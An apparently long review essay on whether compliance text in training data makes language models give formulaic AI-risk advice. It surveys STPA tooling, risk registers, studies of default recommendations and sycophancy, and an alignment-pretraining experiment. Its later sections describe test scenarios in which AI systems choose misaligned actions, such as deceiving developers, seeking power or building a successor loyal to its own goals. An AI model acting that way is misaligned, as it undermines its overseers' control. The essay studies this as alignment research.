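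Mariyanayagam attributes the 0% to the absence of the ENISA guidance from the pretraining data, which is plausible because ENISA published it only in June 2025. Both models did much better on the ISO clauses, even though ENISA's guidance is free and ISO's standard is not. They probably learned the clauses from years of summaries that repeat the clause numbers. A model can learn from such summaries which clause covers secure development without learning much about how to develop software securely.

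Retrieval had a less certain effect on the recommendations. A language model comparing them in pairs preferred those written with retrieval 80.7% of the time, but the human review of the ISO recommendations found high quality with and without it. Finding the correct clause makes advice easier to audit, which helps a company that has to defend its decisions, but the wholesaler would still not know whether to let the payment agent release money.

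### A checklist that the software enforces

Nine of the twelve forestry experts found that information they expected was missing. Software can prevent some such omissions by making the model address every item on a list. The best example uses Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard-analysis method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It assumes that bad interactions between parts can cause accidents even when every part works as designed.

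*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the four steps of STPA. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. Next, they ask how each control action could be unsafe. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe action.

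The third step is a checklist with four questions. Applied to the wholesaler's agent and the action "release a payment", it might produce these answers:

- The agent doesn't release a payment that is due, and a supplier stops delivering.
- The agent releases a payment that it shouldn't, because the invoice is forged.
- The agent releases a payment too early, before the clerk has confirmed a new account number.
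- The agent goes on releasing a batch of payments after the clerk has reported a fraud.

The same four questions can be asked about a brake or an infusion pump, but the answers have to be about the specific system. The drawback is that answering them takes a lot of work. A small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe actions, and four kinds of cause for each make 320 scenarios. People find this tedious, so researchers have tried giving the work to models.

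Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 50 unsafe actions and 50 loss scenarios for an aircraft braking system from the official STPA handbook. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of the unsafe actions as correct and useful, six as correct but useless and five as incorrect. They rated 49 of the 50 loss scenarios as correct and useful. Earlier studies, which used older models and included less information in the prompt, had found about half or fewer of the outputs correct.

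The near-perfect result for loss scenarios deserves some suspicion. The prompt included hazards from the handbook's other examples, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those hazards instead of the brakes. One was "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection." The raters marked all 22 as useful. Another scenario blames the loss of the airframe's integrity on the structural failure of a wing, which adds almost nothing to the hazard. Human raters can evidently approve formulaic content if they ask only whether each item is true and relevant to something on the list. The handbook is also public, so GPT-4o may have seen its examples in training.

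*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system that divides the work differently. The model proposes the losses, the hazards and the control diagram. Ordinary software then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot with a specific unsafe action or explain why none applies. For every unsafe action, the software creates another slot for a rule that would prevent it.

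The software then runs eight automatic checks. One flags words such as "adequate" and "timely" as errors, because nobody can measure whether a system meets a rule that contains them. Others look for missing confidence levels, unverified standards and rules that don't make clear who is responsible. If errors remain, the software won't produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer overrides the block and gives a written reason. The engineer can always read the draft to fix the errors.

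This is a sensible use of a checklist, but the list is only as complete as the control diagram, which the model also produces. If the model leaves a controller out of the diagram, the software creates no slots for it. In tests on three hardware systems, Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183 unsafe actions per system, compared with 45 for GPT-4o.

The explanations for empty slots also need a human reader. When DeepSeek-V3 gave eight incomplete responses, the software recorded them as "not applicable". The record shows what happened, but a hurried reader could mistake a technical failure for a judgement that there was no hazard. A check for vague words also doesn't test whether a precise rule is correct. "The brake must respond within 50 milliseconds" would pass even if the car needs a response within 20.

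Tetteh and colleagues also tested whether written principles in the prompt improve a model's answers. They wrote 20 requests designed to provoke faults such as invented citations and overconfidence, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. The average was 1.03 without any principles and 1.05 with a general list about being helpful, harmless and honest, a difference small enough to be chance. It rose to 1.85 with 21 specific rules, such as making every constraint measurable and giving someone responsibility for it. Some improvement was to be expected, because the requests targeted the kinds of fault that the rules address. Still, the result suggests that a model can follow a detailed standard when given one, and that general principles add little.

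### Rewriting a risk-register entry

A risk register is a table in which an organisation lists its risks, what it will do about them and who is responsible. The faults that experts found in model-written assessments suggest what a good entry needs. Here is a vague entry for the wholesaler's payment agent, followed by a version that a reader could act on. (Both entries and all the figures are invented.)

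| Criterion | Vague entry | Rewritten entry |
|---|---|---|
| Names what the company could lose | Financial and reputational damage | Money in the payment account. The largest regular invoice is €40,000 and a typical one is €6,000. |
| Names who or what could cause the loss | Malicious actors or system errors | A fraudster who poses as an existing supplier by email |
| Describes how it would happen | Unauthorised or erroneous actions by the AI agent | A forged invoice gives a new account number. The agent changes the supplier's record and pays. The bank cannot recall the money. |
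| Gives figures, with a range and their source | Likelihood: medium. Impact: high. | Two forged invoices arrived last year, according to the clerk's records. The agent might pay 30% of them (a guess; the range is 10% to 80%). |
| Sets a control that someone can check | Implement adequate controls and ensure human oversight | The agent has no permission to edit bank details. The clerk phones the supplier on the old number before changing an account. |
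| Names a person and a date | IT department, ongoing | The finance manager removes the permission before the agent goes live on 1 March. |
| States what would change the decision | Review regularly | In February the finance manager sends the agent 20 forged invoices. If it drafts a payment to any new account, the clerk continues to release all payments. |

The first two criteria and the one about a named person come from the forestry experts' complaints. The criterion about figures addresses those experts' complaint about arbitrary scores and the simulated experts' narrow ranges. It also keeps information that would be lost by sorting risks into bands. The ban on words like "adequate" comes from the STPA software, and the last criterion comes from the field studies of checklists.

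With these figures, the wholesaler can decide whether the control is worth the time it takes, which it could not do from ratings of "medium" and "high". Without the control, the expected loss is about €3,600 a year (2 forged invoices × 30% × €6,000), with a range from €1,200 to €9,600, and a single bad case could cost €40,000. If suppliers change their accounts 30 times a year and each call takes ten minutes, the calls take only five hours a year, so the wholesaler should make them.

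The rewritten entry would also change with the facts, while the vague one would not. The second wholesaler could delete the rewritten entry because its bank pays only twelve fixed accounts, so a forged invoice with a new account number could not lead to a payment.

However, a model could invent details to meet these criteria, such as the two forged invoices and the clerk's records, and the entry would look just as good. Reviewers should therefore trace each figure to its source. If the wholesaler has not supplied a figure, the model should request it or give a range marked as a guess, as the entry does for the share of forged invoices that the agent might pay. The February test would then replace that guess with a measurement.

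## What models recommend by default when asked for advice

Experts can judge whether a model's risk assessment is generic, but they can't tell from one assessment whether the model would have written much the same thing for a different company. Researchers can test this by asking a model a question many times with different details and checking whether the recommendation changes.

Studies of this kind test the third step of the claim, that formulaic reasoning appears in advice. Most concern business strategy, careers or personal problems rather than AI risk. None measured how much compliance text a model had learned from, and none changed a model's pretraining data, so the first two steps remain untested. There is also little evidence on the fourth step, that formulaic reasoning makes the advice worse, because few of the questions had a known right answer.

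### Alex Sidorenko's claim about risk matrices

Alex Sidorenko, a risk manager who blogs and sells courses as RISK-ACADEMY, makes the claim most directly. In the 2025 post *Which LLM is Better for Risk Management?*, Sidorenko answers "None of them." According to the post, ChatGPT praises risk matrices, Claude explains how to set up a company-wide risk framework, and Copilot suggests heat maps, which are coloured risk matrices. Sidorenko blames the training data. A model predicts the most probable next word, which Sidorenko takes to mean the most frequent one. In this account, models recommend risk matrices and risk registers, whether or not they work, because the web is full of pages about them.

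Sidorenko is right that risk matrices can mislead, as Cox's examples show. The explanation is harder to check, because nobody has published a count of how often web pages recommend them. Sidorenko also says that models' answers include the flaws of risk matrices when a user cites the research. If so, the models have learned the criticism as well as the popular advice, and the problem is that their answers leave it out until a user brings it up.

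A second post, RISK-ACADEMY's *Why I don’t trust ChatGPT with risk management*, reports that Sidorenko published a benchmark of the major models in August 2025 and that none was "fit for purpose". Both posts link to the benchmark's website, but neither gives the number of questions, the scoring rule or any model's score, and no published account of the method or data is known. The post adds that "thinking models", which reason at length before they answer, are getting better. Those models presumably learned from much the same web pages as the others, so how often a method appears on the web can't be the only thing that determines whether a model recommends it.

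Sidorenko also has a product to sell, a rival tool he built that is advertised in RISK-ACADEMY's *Try RAW@AI, probably the best risk management AI assistant on the planet*. In the trade magazine StrategicRISK, a risk manager who is apparently Sidorenko describes building an AI knowledge base from his own articles, videos, workshops and books, and calls the result "a digital version of me". If the benchmark's answer key reflects the opinions in that material, a tool built on it has an advantage. The claim may still be true, but nobody else can check it without the data.

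Readers can try the test Sidorenko proposes by telling a model that their company is considering a major acquisition and asking how to approach the risk assessment. Under this test, a model fails if it describes how to identify, assess and mitigate risks, and passes if it asks what decision the company faces and which uncertainties affect the value of the deal.

The test question gives no facts about the acquisition and asks for an approach to a risk assessment, so a model that describes a process has answered it. Sidorenko's preferred reply would also read the same for almost any company. Asking for the missing facts is probably more useful than listing steps, but the test can't show whether a model would use them. A better version would give the price and the target's accounts, and mention that the target's largest customer can leave a month after the sale. The tester would then change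 the customer's contract to ten years and see whether the recommendation changed.

### Seven strategic choices

Business strategy scholars have made the same argument about frequency. *Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) uses conceptual analysis and benchmark data to argue that language models' strengths and weaknesses both come from their sensitivity to how often things appear in the training data.

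The largest test of strategic advice appeared in *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, had seven models choose between two options in each of seven common dilemmas, with 50 runs per model. The models came from six developers, since ChatGPT and GPT-5 counted separately. The dilemmas were:

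- exploring new markets or exploiting existing ones
- centralising or decentralising authority
- short-term or long-term performance
- competing or collaborating
- radical or incremental innovation
- differentiation (a distinctive product at a higher price) or commoditisation (a standard product at low cost)
- automating work or augmenting the people who do it.

On most of these choices, nearly all the models leaned the same way, favouring differentiation, augmentation and the long term. Romasanta and colleagues call this preference for fashionable ideas over reasoned ones "trendslop". The models were clearly divided only on whether to explore or exploit.

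They then tried to change ChatGPT's answers by varying the prompt in over 15,000 trials and the description of the organisation in over 15,000 more. In the prompts, they reversed the options, told the model it was the manager, demanded a list of pros and cons, or promised a reward. The descriptions varied in detail and covered organisations such as a bank, a technology start-up and a non-profit.

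| Change | Effect on the share of answers that followed the usual preference |
|---|---|
| Any new prompt, for differentiation and augmentation | Fell by less than 2% |
| New prompts, for the other five dilemmas | Moved by 22% on average, up or down |
| Reversing the order of the options | Fell by 19% |
| Describing the organisation | Moved by 11% on average, up or down |

The order of the options affected recommendations more than facts about the organisation did, although it should have no effect. This is the study's most worrying result for anyone who wants advice that fits their case. It also makes the exact size of any preference doubtful, since part of it depends on which option came first.

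The small effect of context is less conclusive. Romasanta and colleagues name industries and types of organisation as the settings, and a bank, a hospital and a construction company could all have good reason to plan for the long term. If the right answer differed in only one setting out of ten, a good adviser's answers wouldn't change much either. The researchers treat an even split between the options as neutral, but a good adviser has no reason to recommend each option half the time. Forced choices also hide how strong a preference is, because a model that finds one option slightly better might choose it in all 50 runs.

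A more decisive test would use facts that clearly favour the unfashionable option. It might compare a company that sells plain cement to builders who buy on price alone, and has the lowest costs in its region, with one that sells hand-built kitchens to customers who rarely ask about price. If a model recommended differentiation to both, its advice to the cement company would be distorted as well as predictable. Romasanta and colleagues cite Walmart and Costco as proof that low cost can be a winning strategy, so they could build such cases from real companies.

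Some defaults disappear once a model has relevant facts. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested product recommendations and found that models almost always chose established brands when the products were otherwise identical, which may be a reasonable choice for a customer with no other information. When the products differed in quality at all, established brands no longer dominated, and product details explained 82% of the variation in recommendations. The brand default is therefore a poor guide to what a model would recommend in a real comparison, and a governance default could disappear just as easily.

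ChatGPT frequently recommended both options when it didn't have to choose, such as low cost and differentiation. Romasanta and colleagues call this the "hybrid trap", because a company that tries to do both may do neither well. In AI risk, though, a mixture can be the best advice. If the wholesaler's agent drafts payments and a clerk releases them, the arrangement combines automation and augmentation, and it works because each part addresses a particular fact about the case. A model that recommended this to the second wholesaler, whose bank pays only twelve fixed accounts, might be hedging.

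Romasanta and colleagues say the cause is the training data, where blog posts praise differentiation and words like "commoditization" have negative connotations. They do not report testing this explanation by searching a corpus or comparing models trained on different data. In *Fortune*, Rogelberg (2026), *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, nevertheless presented it as something the researchers had noted about the models, writing that they repeat key phrases according to how often those phrases appeared in training. The article also attributes the 15,000 simulations to all seven models, although the prompt and context trials used only ChatGPT.

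### The models' estimates of extinction risk

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Kauk took the question word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, so the models' estimates could be compared directly with the researchers'.

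| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

Most models' figures are averages of five answers, whereas each researcher answered once. Averaging narrows the spread, but Kauk's reliability figures imply that single model answers would have had a standard deviation of roughly 5.8 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'. Newer models agreed with each other more closely, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points for those released on or after 5 March 2026, compared with 5.5 for those released earlier.

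This agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right, because the models share developers and much of their training data, much as the five simulated cybercrime experts shared a single model. Someone who asks one model, or even five, could easily conclude that informed people agree on about 10%, when the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

Kauk thinks the models probably echo their training data, including published polls of experts, and that choices in post-training also shape their answers. As evidence, 18% of the models' explanations contained a word such as "survey", "expert" or "researcher". This count is rough because it would include an explanation whose only point was that researchers might fail to solve the problem, and it would miss a model that relied on a poll without mentioning it.

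The models' median was twice the researchers' median in the 2023 survey, and their mean was well below the researchers' mean, so the models weren't simply repeating the survey's result. Their answers also varied with price, which Kauk used as a rough measure of capability. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. This might be because more expensive models learned from different text, reasoned differently or had different post-training.

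Even if the models were repeating training data, they probably weren't repeating compliance text. Kauk also had them choose the most likely cause of such a catastrophe from four options. They chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers, competition between companies or countries in 10%, organisational failure in 1% and malicious use in almost none.

Organisational failure is the option closest to compliance text. Kauk's prompt described it as weak safety culture and organisations that suppress concerns about risk, the kinds of problem that NIST's Govern function addresses. If compliance text dominated everything models write about AI risk, the models would surely have chosen this option more often. Their answers look much more like the literature on existential risk, in which loss of control is a central concern.

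### How the wording of a question selects a genre

Kauk's result doesn't rule out compliance-style answers to other questions, because the prompt was written in the style of the existential-risk literature. Its main question was about extinction and disempowerment, and models had to choose exactly one of four causes taken from a paper on catastrophic AI risks by Hendrycks and colleagues. Loss of control is also an obvious fit for a question about humanity losing power, whatever the model was trained on. Kauk used only one English prompt, so we don't know how much the answers depend on its wording.

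The wording of a question gives a model evidence about what kind of text should follow. A question about "existential risk" uses the language of essays and expert surveys, while a request for an "AI risk assessment" or a "governance framework" uses the language of consultancy pages and standards. "Can I let this thing pay my suppliers?" reads like a forum post, which might get a reply about someone's experience with a forged invoice. A model could therefore give formulaic advice to a compliance manager and specific advice to a shopkeeper with the same problem.

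An experiment could test this by varying the wording and the facts together. Suppose that researchers asked a model about the two wholesalers many times and counted how often it advised against letting the agent release payments. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Request | Bank cannot recall payments | Bank caps payments and pays only fixed accounts |
|---|---|---|
| "Write an AI risk assessment for our invoice agent." | 45% | 40% |
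| "Should I let this agent release payments?" | 90% | 25% |

If the decisive facts change the recommendation by only 5 percentage points with the first request but by 65 with the second, the model can tell the two cases apart, but the vocabulary of compliance keeps it from applying that ability. If the difference were only 5 points with both requests, the problem would go beyond vocabulary, and rewording the question wouldn't help. No known published study has made this comparison for a decision about deploying AI.

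The short security instruction in LISAA is indirect evidence that prompt wording can get a model to use knowledge it already has. But the instruction specified what to look for, which is a bigger change than replacing "Should I" with "Write a risk assessment".

Someone who requests a risk assessment may want a document in the standard form, so a model that supplies one has arguably done as it was told. A good consultant might use the same headings, but would also write under one of them that the agent must not be able to edit bank details. Evaluators should therefore check whether the recommendation includes the decisive fact and give less weight to whether the document looks standard.

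If a question's wording determines the genre of the answer, compliance text would mainly affect answers to questions phrased in similar language. That claim is narrower than Sidorenko's but more troubling for companies, because the people there who ask about AI risk often use compliance vocabulary.

### Recommendations in favour of AI

Models may also make AI look too attractive by default, which could affect their advice on AI risk. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested 11 models in three ways.

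The study began with 100 requests for five recommendations on what to invest in, what to study, which career to choose or what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually as the first item. It was in nearly every list about studies and start-ups, 61% of those about careers and 41% of those about investments.

Trabelsi and colleagues call this result prominence rather than bias because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear in such lists. Every request asked for the top, best or most promising current options, and the researchers cite concurrent work which found that such phrases make models recommend AI more often. Someone who asked for "a reliable career for the next thirty years" might get a different list.

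In the second test, Trabelsi and colleagues compared the models' salary predictions with actual pay in 2,004 job records from the US Department of Labor. Half the jobs had AI-related titles, and the researchers matched them with the other half by year, occupation, state, industry, full-time status and wage level. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. The researchers then swapped the titles within 495 matched pairs and changed nothing else. An AI-related title raised the predicted salary by 10.2%, whereas pay in the records was only 2.7% higher for the AI jobs.

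Suppose a model predicts a salary of $120,000 for a job with an ordinary title. Given an AI title and the same details, it would predict about $132,200, but the difference in the records would justify only about $123,200.

However, the benchmark may be unfair to the models. The records give the prevailing wage, roughly the going rate for an occupation, place and skill level. Employers have to pay at least that much and may pay more. Because Trabelsi and colleagues matched the jobs on occupation, state and wage level, the prevailing wages in each pair were bound to be similar, and a real premium for AI work could have been almost invisible. The models estimated annual salaries, so their higher estimates for the AI jobs may have been correct. Swapping the titles still shows that the title alone affects the prediction, but it doesn't show how much of the effect is a mistake.

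In the third test, the models estimated how many degrees and other credentials a university programme awarded in a year. They overestimated AI programmes by 28% relative to similar computing programmes. This test has a better benchmark because the outcome is a simple count. But about a third of the programmes awarded nothing that year, and the gap fell to 15% when the researchers used only programmes with a record from the previous year. Programmes without such a record probably account for a good part of the 28% gap.

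Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several origins for the bias: enthusiasm about AI in the training data, models' identity as AI assistants, preference training that rewards ambitious answers, and model-written text that returns to the web. They didn't test any of these.

None of the three tests concerned whether to deploy an AI system, so a bias in favour of deployment is only a possibility. If it exists, compliance text could help to hide it. A model might favour the wholesaler's agent because it is AI and then add seven standard precautions, which would make a bad decision look careful.

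Researchers could test whether the label "AI" changes a model's advice by describing the same software under two names. The software could create payments, edit bank details and release money, and it would be called "an AI agent" in one version and "an accounting script" in the other, with the same error rate and the same exposure to forged invoices. If the model recommended a governance committee and an impact assessment only for the AI version, the label would be triggering formulaic advice. If the model approved the AI version more often, that would be pro-AI bias. A small effect might be justified, since "AI agent" suggests software that strangers can manipulate with instructions, so researchers would have to specify in both versions whether this is possible.

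### From popular text to a default answer

Models sometimes have strong defaults that are rare in their training data, so a recommendation that is popular on the web and that models also give did not necessarily come from the web. Sidorenko, Romasanta and colleagues, and many other critics conclude that it must have, which is an understandable inference given how pretraining works.

For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by giving four models simple requests such as "Write a story." More than half the stories contained "lighthouse", and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara" and "clockmaker". The name "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often as in recent published novels.

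The researchers then searched the training data of Olmo 3, which provided one of the four models. The 11 words were rare in its web data, and only 3.8% of the stories in its post-training data contained any of them. The share was higher in the stories used for preference training (8.0%) and reinforcement learning (10.9%) than in the example conversations (3.0%). These rates are still much too low for frequency alone to explain the result, so the models' output is a poor guide to how common the words are in the training data.

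A similar pattern appears with single words. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to "pick a word", and they answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. That word is far from the most common in English, so overall frequency would have been a poor guide to their answers. It may be a common answer to that particular question, which would fit the argument about genre.

Unlike stories, advice can be right or wrong, which further complicates the inference. Some advice is popular because it works, and a model might recommend it for the same reason. Raters who score a model's answers have also read popular advice and may reward it because it is familiar. Risk matrices could therefore be common both on the web and in models' answers even if pretraining did little to make models prefer them.

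Suppose a model would recommend risk matrices with 90% probability if the corpus were the main cause, and with 80% probability if the raters were. Someone who considers the two explanations equally likely, then sees the model recommend a risk matrix, should raise the probability of the corpus explanation only from 50% to 53% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8)). The figures are invented, but an answer is weak evidence for either explanation whenever both predict it with similar probability.

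#### Preference training and other post-training

The best evidence for post-training as a rival cause comes from personal advice. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model replies to 1,280 situations that people had described on Reddit. It sorted the replies into five approaches, including supportive reassurance, constructive challenge and neutral practical help. Human replies took the reassuring approach 46.2% of the time, compared with between 91.3% and 99.8% for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

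Kumar and colleagues looked for the origin of this default by giving a larger set of situations to versions of Olmo 3 7B saved at successive stages of training.

| Stage of training | Share of reassuring replies |
|---|---|
| Base model | 26.9% |
| After training on example conversations | 70.2% |
| After preference training | 78.2% |
| Final assistant | 74.0% |

The base model, already trained on web text, reassured people much less often than the final assistant did. Most of the increase came from training on example conversations, before any preference training. Kumar and colleagues used a language model to classify the replies, but the share of reassuring replies rose with all three models they tried as judges.

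If advice on AI risk works the same way, models may recommend governance committees mostly because of the examples that developers chose. But it may not, because reassurance is a matter of tone, while a risk matrix is a method that a model has to learn about somewhere. Raters can reward a model for recommending risk matrices only if it already does so some of the time.

A model's default advice can be better than more varied advice. When Kumar and colleagues trained a model to imitate human replies, its approaches became as varied as people's, but human raters thought its advice was worse. The varied replies were often cynical, or comforted people without helping them think. An evaluation that counted only how often the model's recommendations changed would have missed this drop in quality.

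Other work suggests that pretraining and post-training act together. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measured how much different suggestions, such as one from a professor or an unreliable stranger, shifted a model's answers. The order of the suggestions by influence was broadly the same in the base models as in the finished assistants, but in several model families post-training made the differences much larger. Similarly, the corpus could give a model a mild preference for risk matrices, and post-training could then strengthen it until the model recommends them almost every time.

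Human raters can also pass on habits from the training corpus. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research in which people tended to prefer answers to which a base model assigned high probability, even when the alternatives were equally correct. Preference training would then preserve conventional advice without anyone intending it. The choice of examples also matters, since *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that the same training method narrowed Olmo 3's answers by different amounts depending on the data. Controlled experiments in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) confirm that one-sided post-training can make a single view the default and make a model less responsive to instructions to take the other side.

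#### Question format and pleasant wording

When a model is forced to choose between options, their order can produce a default. In a technical report, Alonso (2026) had 42 models make 48,316 choices between pairs of words such as "sweet" and "bitter", with nothing at stake. The models chose whichever word came first 60.4% of the time. An evaluator who always listed "conduct a risk assessment" first could mistake this effect of order for a preference.

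Such habits can also develop as a model makes a series of decisions. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that when models repeatedly chose between options with uncertain rewards, small accidental differences, such as the order of the options, turned into stable preferences. A model that helps a company with one AI project after another might settle on a set of controls in the same way, though nobody has tested this.

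Alonso also found strong preferences that didn't depend on order. With both orders combined, the models chose "sweet" over "bitter" 90.6% of the time and "smooth" over "rough" 88.3% of the time. These choices involve no advice, so a preference for pleasant language may explain part of the strategy results. "Augmentation" sounds kinder than "automation", and "commodity" is an unflattering word for a product. Psychologists use the term "social desirability bias" for people's tendency to give answers that others will approve of. A model could learn something like it from the corpus, where pleasant words appear in approving sentences, or from raters who like agreeable answers.

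Compliance text is full of approving words such as "robust", "responsible" and "accountable". To test whether these words influence a model, researchers could offer it the same control under two names. For example, "a robust human oversight framework" and "a clerk who checks each payment" might describe the same arrangement. If the model chose the first, it would be responding to the name.

Each of the possible causes predicts something different, so researchers could separate them with a few tests:

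| Possible cause of a default recommendation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Question format | Reverse the options, then ask for a free answer | The recommendation changes |
| Pleasant wording | Rename the options but keep the facts | The recommendation follows the attractive name |
| Post-training | Give the same cases to the base model and the finished assistant | The default is weak or absent in the base model |
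| Compliance text in the corpus | Train models that differ only in their share of compliance text | The default grows with that share |

Several causes could operate at once, so evidence for one wouldn't rule out the others. Anyone with access to a chatbot can test the effects of format and wording in an afternoon. Testing the effect of post-training requires a model whose developer has released the base version, as the Allen Institute for AI did with Olmo 3. Only testing the effect of the corpus requires researchers to change a model's training data.

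## Experiments that change the training data

Nobody has published an experiment that varies the amount of compliance text in a model's training data. The nearest experiments changed what models learned about how AI systems behave, then measured the models' own behaviour. They test part of the claim's second step, which is whether a model picks up patterns from text that only describes behaviour. They come close to testing the third step, because they check whether those patterns appear in the model's behaviour, but they don't test advice on AI risk. They don't test the first or fourth step.

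### Four models with different text about AI

The web contains a lot of science fiction about murderous computers and many research papers about models that might deceive their developers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on such text makes a model behave worse when it answers as an AI assistant.

The researchers compared four models that differed in the amount and kind of text about AI they were trained on. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM, and midtraining used another 50 billion. Each run took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips.

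The experiment had four parts:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one aligned (in keeping with what the people in charge want) and one misaligned. In one question, an AI has to design its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own.
2. For 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar sources, other models wrote documents about AI systems in comparable situations. Each question got about 2,800 documents in which the AI acts well and about as many in which it acts badly. They took the form of news stories, research papers, film summaries and so on, and explained why the AI rejected the alternative.
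3. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks. These served as a held-out test.
4. They told each model that it was an AI assistant and recorded which action it chose. They used eight versions of the prompt, with the options in both orders.

| Model | Text about AI | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
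| Unfiltered | Whatever the web contained | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI, about 1% of tokens | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI, about 1% of tokens | 9% | 6% |

The held-out results matter more, because a good score on the article questions could come from semantic duplicates among the thousands of similar examples in the training data. On the held-out questions, which had no matching documents, the aligned examples still cut misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, so the model had learned something more general. The held-out questions weren't entirely independent, since a single model wrote both sets in the same format and about many of the same dangers.

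The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. Scores of 45% and 51% are both close to the 50% expected from a model that had no preference or always chose the first option. On the held-out questions, adding misaligned examples made no difference. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model per condition, because of the cost, so a gap of six points could be an accident of training, though a drop of 36 points is much less likely to be one.

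Filtering had a clear effect, but the cause is uncertain. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including both general discussion of AI and stories about evil machines. The researchers replaced this data with repeats of other pages. The filtered model may have done better because it had learned less about misbehaving AI, or less about AI in general.

### What remained after post-training

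Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They tested each model with a prompt telling it to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model with added aligned examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered one. Differences created in pretraining can therefore survive fairly ordinary post-training.

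However, the safety examples in this post-training mostly concerned people who misuse a model, for instance by asking for dangerous information, rather than the behaviour in the test, where models deceive people or seek power. Post-training examples about the tested behaviour might remove more of the difference. Similarly, post-training on a few thousand good answers to questions like the wholesaler's might outweigh the effect of a great deal of compliance text on a model's advice.

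After post-training, the model with added misaligned examples made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model, the opposite of what we would expect if more examples of a behaviour simply made it more likely. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a behaviour can make it easier to train away later. If so, a base model trained on more compliance text could become an assistant that gives *less* formulaic advice, provided its developer discouraged formulaic answers in post-training.

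The timing of the added documents also mattered. In further runs, the researchers added documents only in midtraining, the last 9% of the base model's training, or only in an extra stage that made up the last 1%. These late additions changed the base models' choices more than documents spread over all of training did, with about a tenth as much added text. After post-training, however, aligned examples worked slightly better when spread throughout training. The model trained that way made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that had them only in the last 1%.

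A count of compliance text in the whole corpus could therefore be misleading. A small batch of exam questions in midtraining might influence a model more than a larger number of web pages used months earlier in training. Developers add such batches. Tice and colleagues put a billion tokens of multiple-choice material into midtraining to familiarize their models with the test format.

### From a model's conduct to its advice

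The added documents described what AI systems did and why, and the models' choices changed even though the documents contained no instructions to the models or example chats. This makes it more plausible that compliance text could affect behaviour, since it is also largely descriptive. NIST's subcategories, for example, describe organisations in which people have understood, managed and documented their risks. A model might learn from thousands of such sentences that sensible organisations deal with AI this way, and recommend the same approach to everyone.

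But the experiment is far from showing that this happens. Its documents described AI systems, and the prompt told the model that it was an AI system. Compliance text mostly describes organisations, and a wholesaler who asks about a payment agent doesn't tell the model to act as a compliance officer. Tice and colleagues also wrote thousands of documents to match particular situations, whereas the compliance text in a web corpus covers many subjects, from privacy to fire doors.

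The two-option format is a bigger obstacle. Every question had one aligned answer that did not depend on small details of the case, so a model that had only learned to choose the more responsible-sounding option would have scored very well. In advice, the same habit could be the fault that critics complain about. "Halt the launch and escalate" sounds more responsible than "launch with an employee approving each refund", even when the second is the better decision.

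The late additions suggest a cheaper way to run the missing experiment. If a full run of 550 billion tokens takes 20,000 chip-hours, then training on one billion more tokens at the same speed takes about 36, before any post-training. Researchers could start from an existing open base model, such as Olmo 3's, and train three copies of it on extra text:

- compliance text about AI
- the same amount of text about particular AI deployments, such as incident reports and engineers' discussions
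- the same amount of text on unrelated subjects.

The third copy is needed because extra text can have side effects. When Tice and colleagues added aligned examples throughout training, the finished model's average score on seven general tests fell from 49% to 45%, and its score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55%. A model that gave worse advice after training on compliance text might just have become worse at reasoning.

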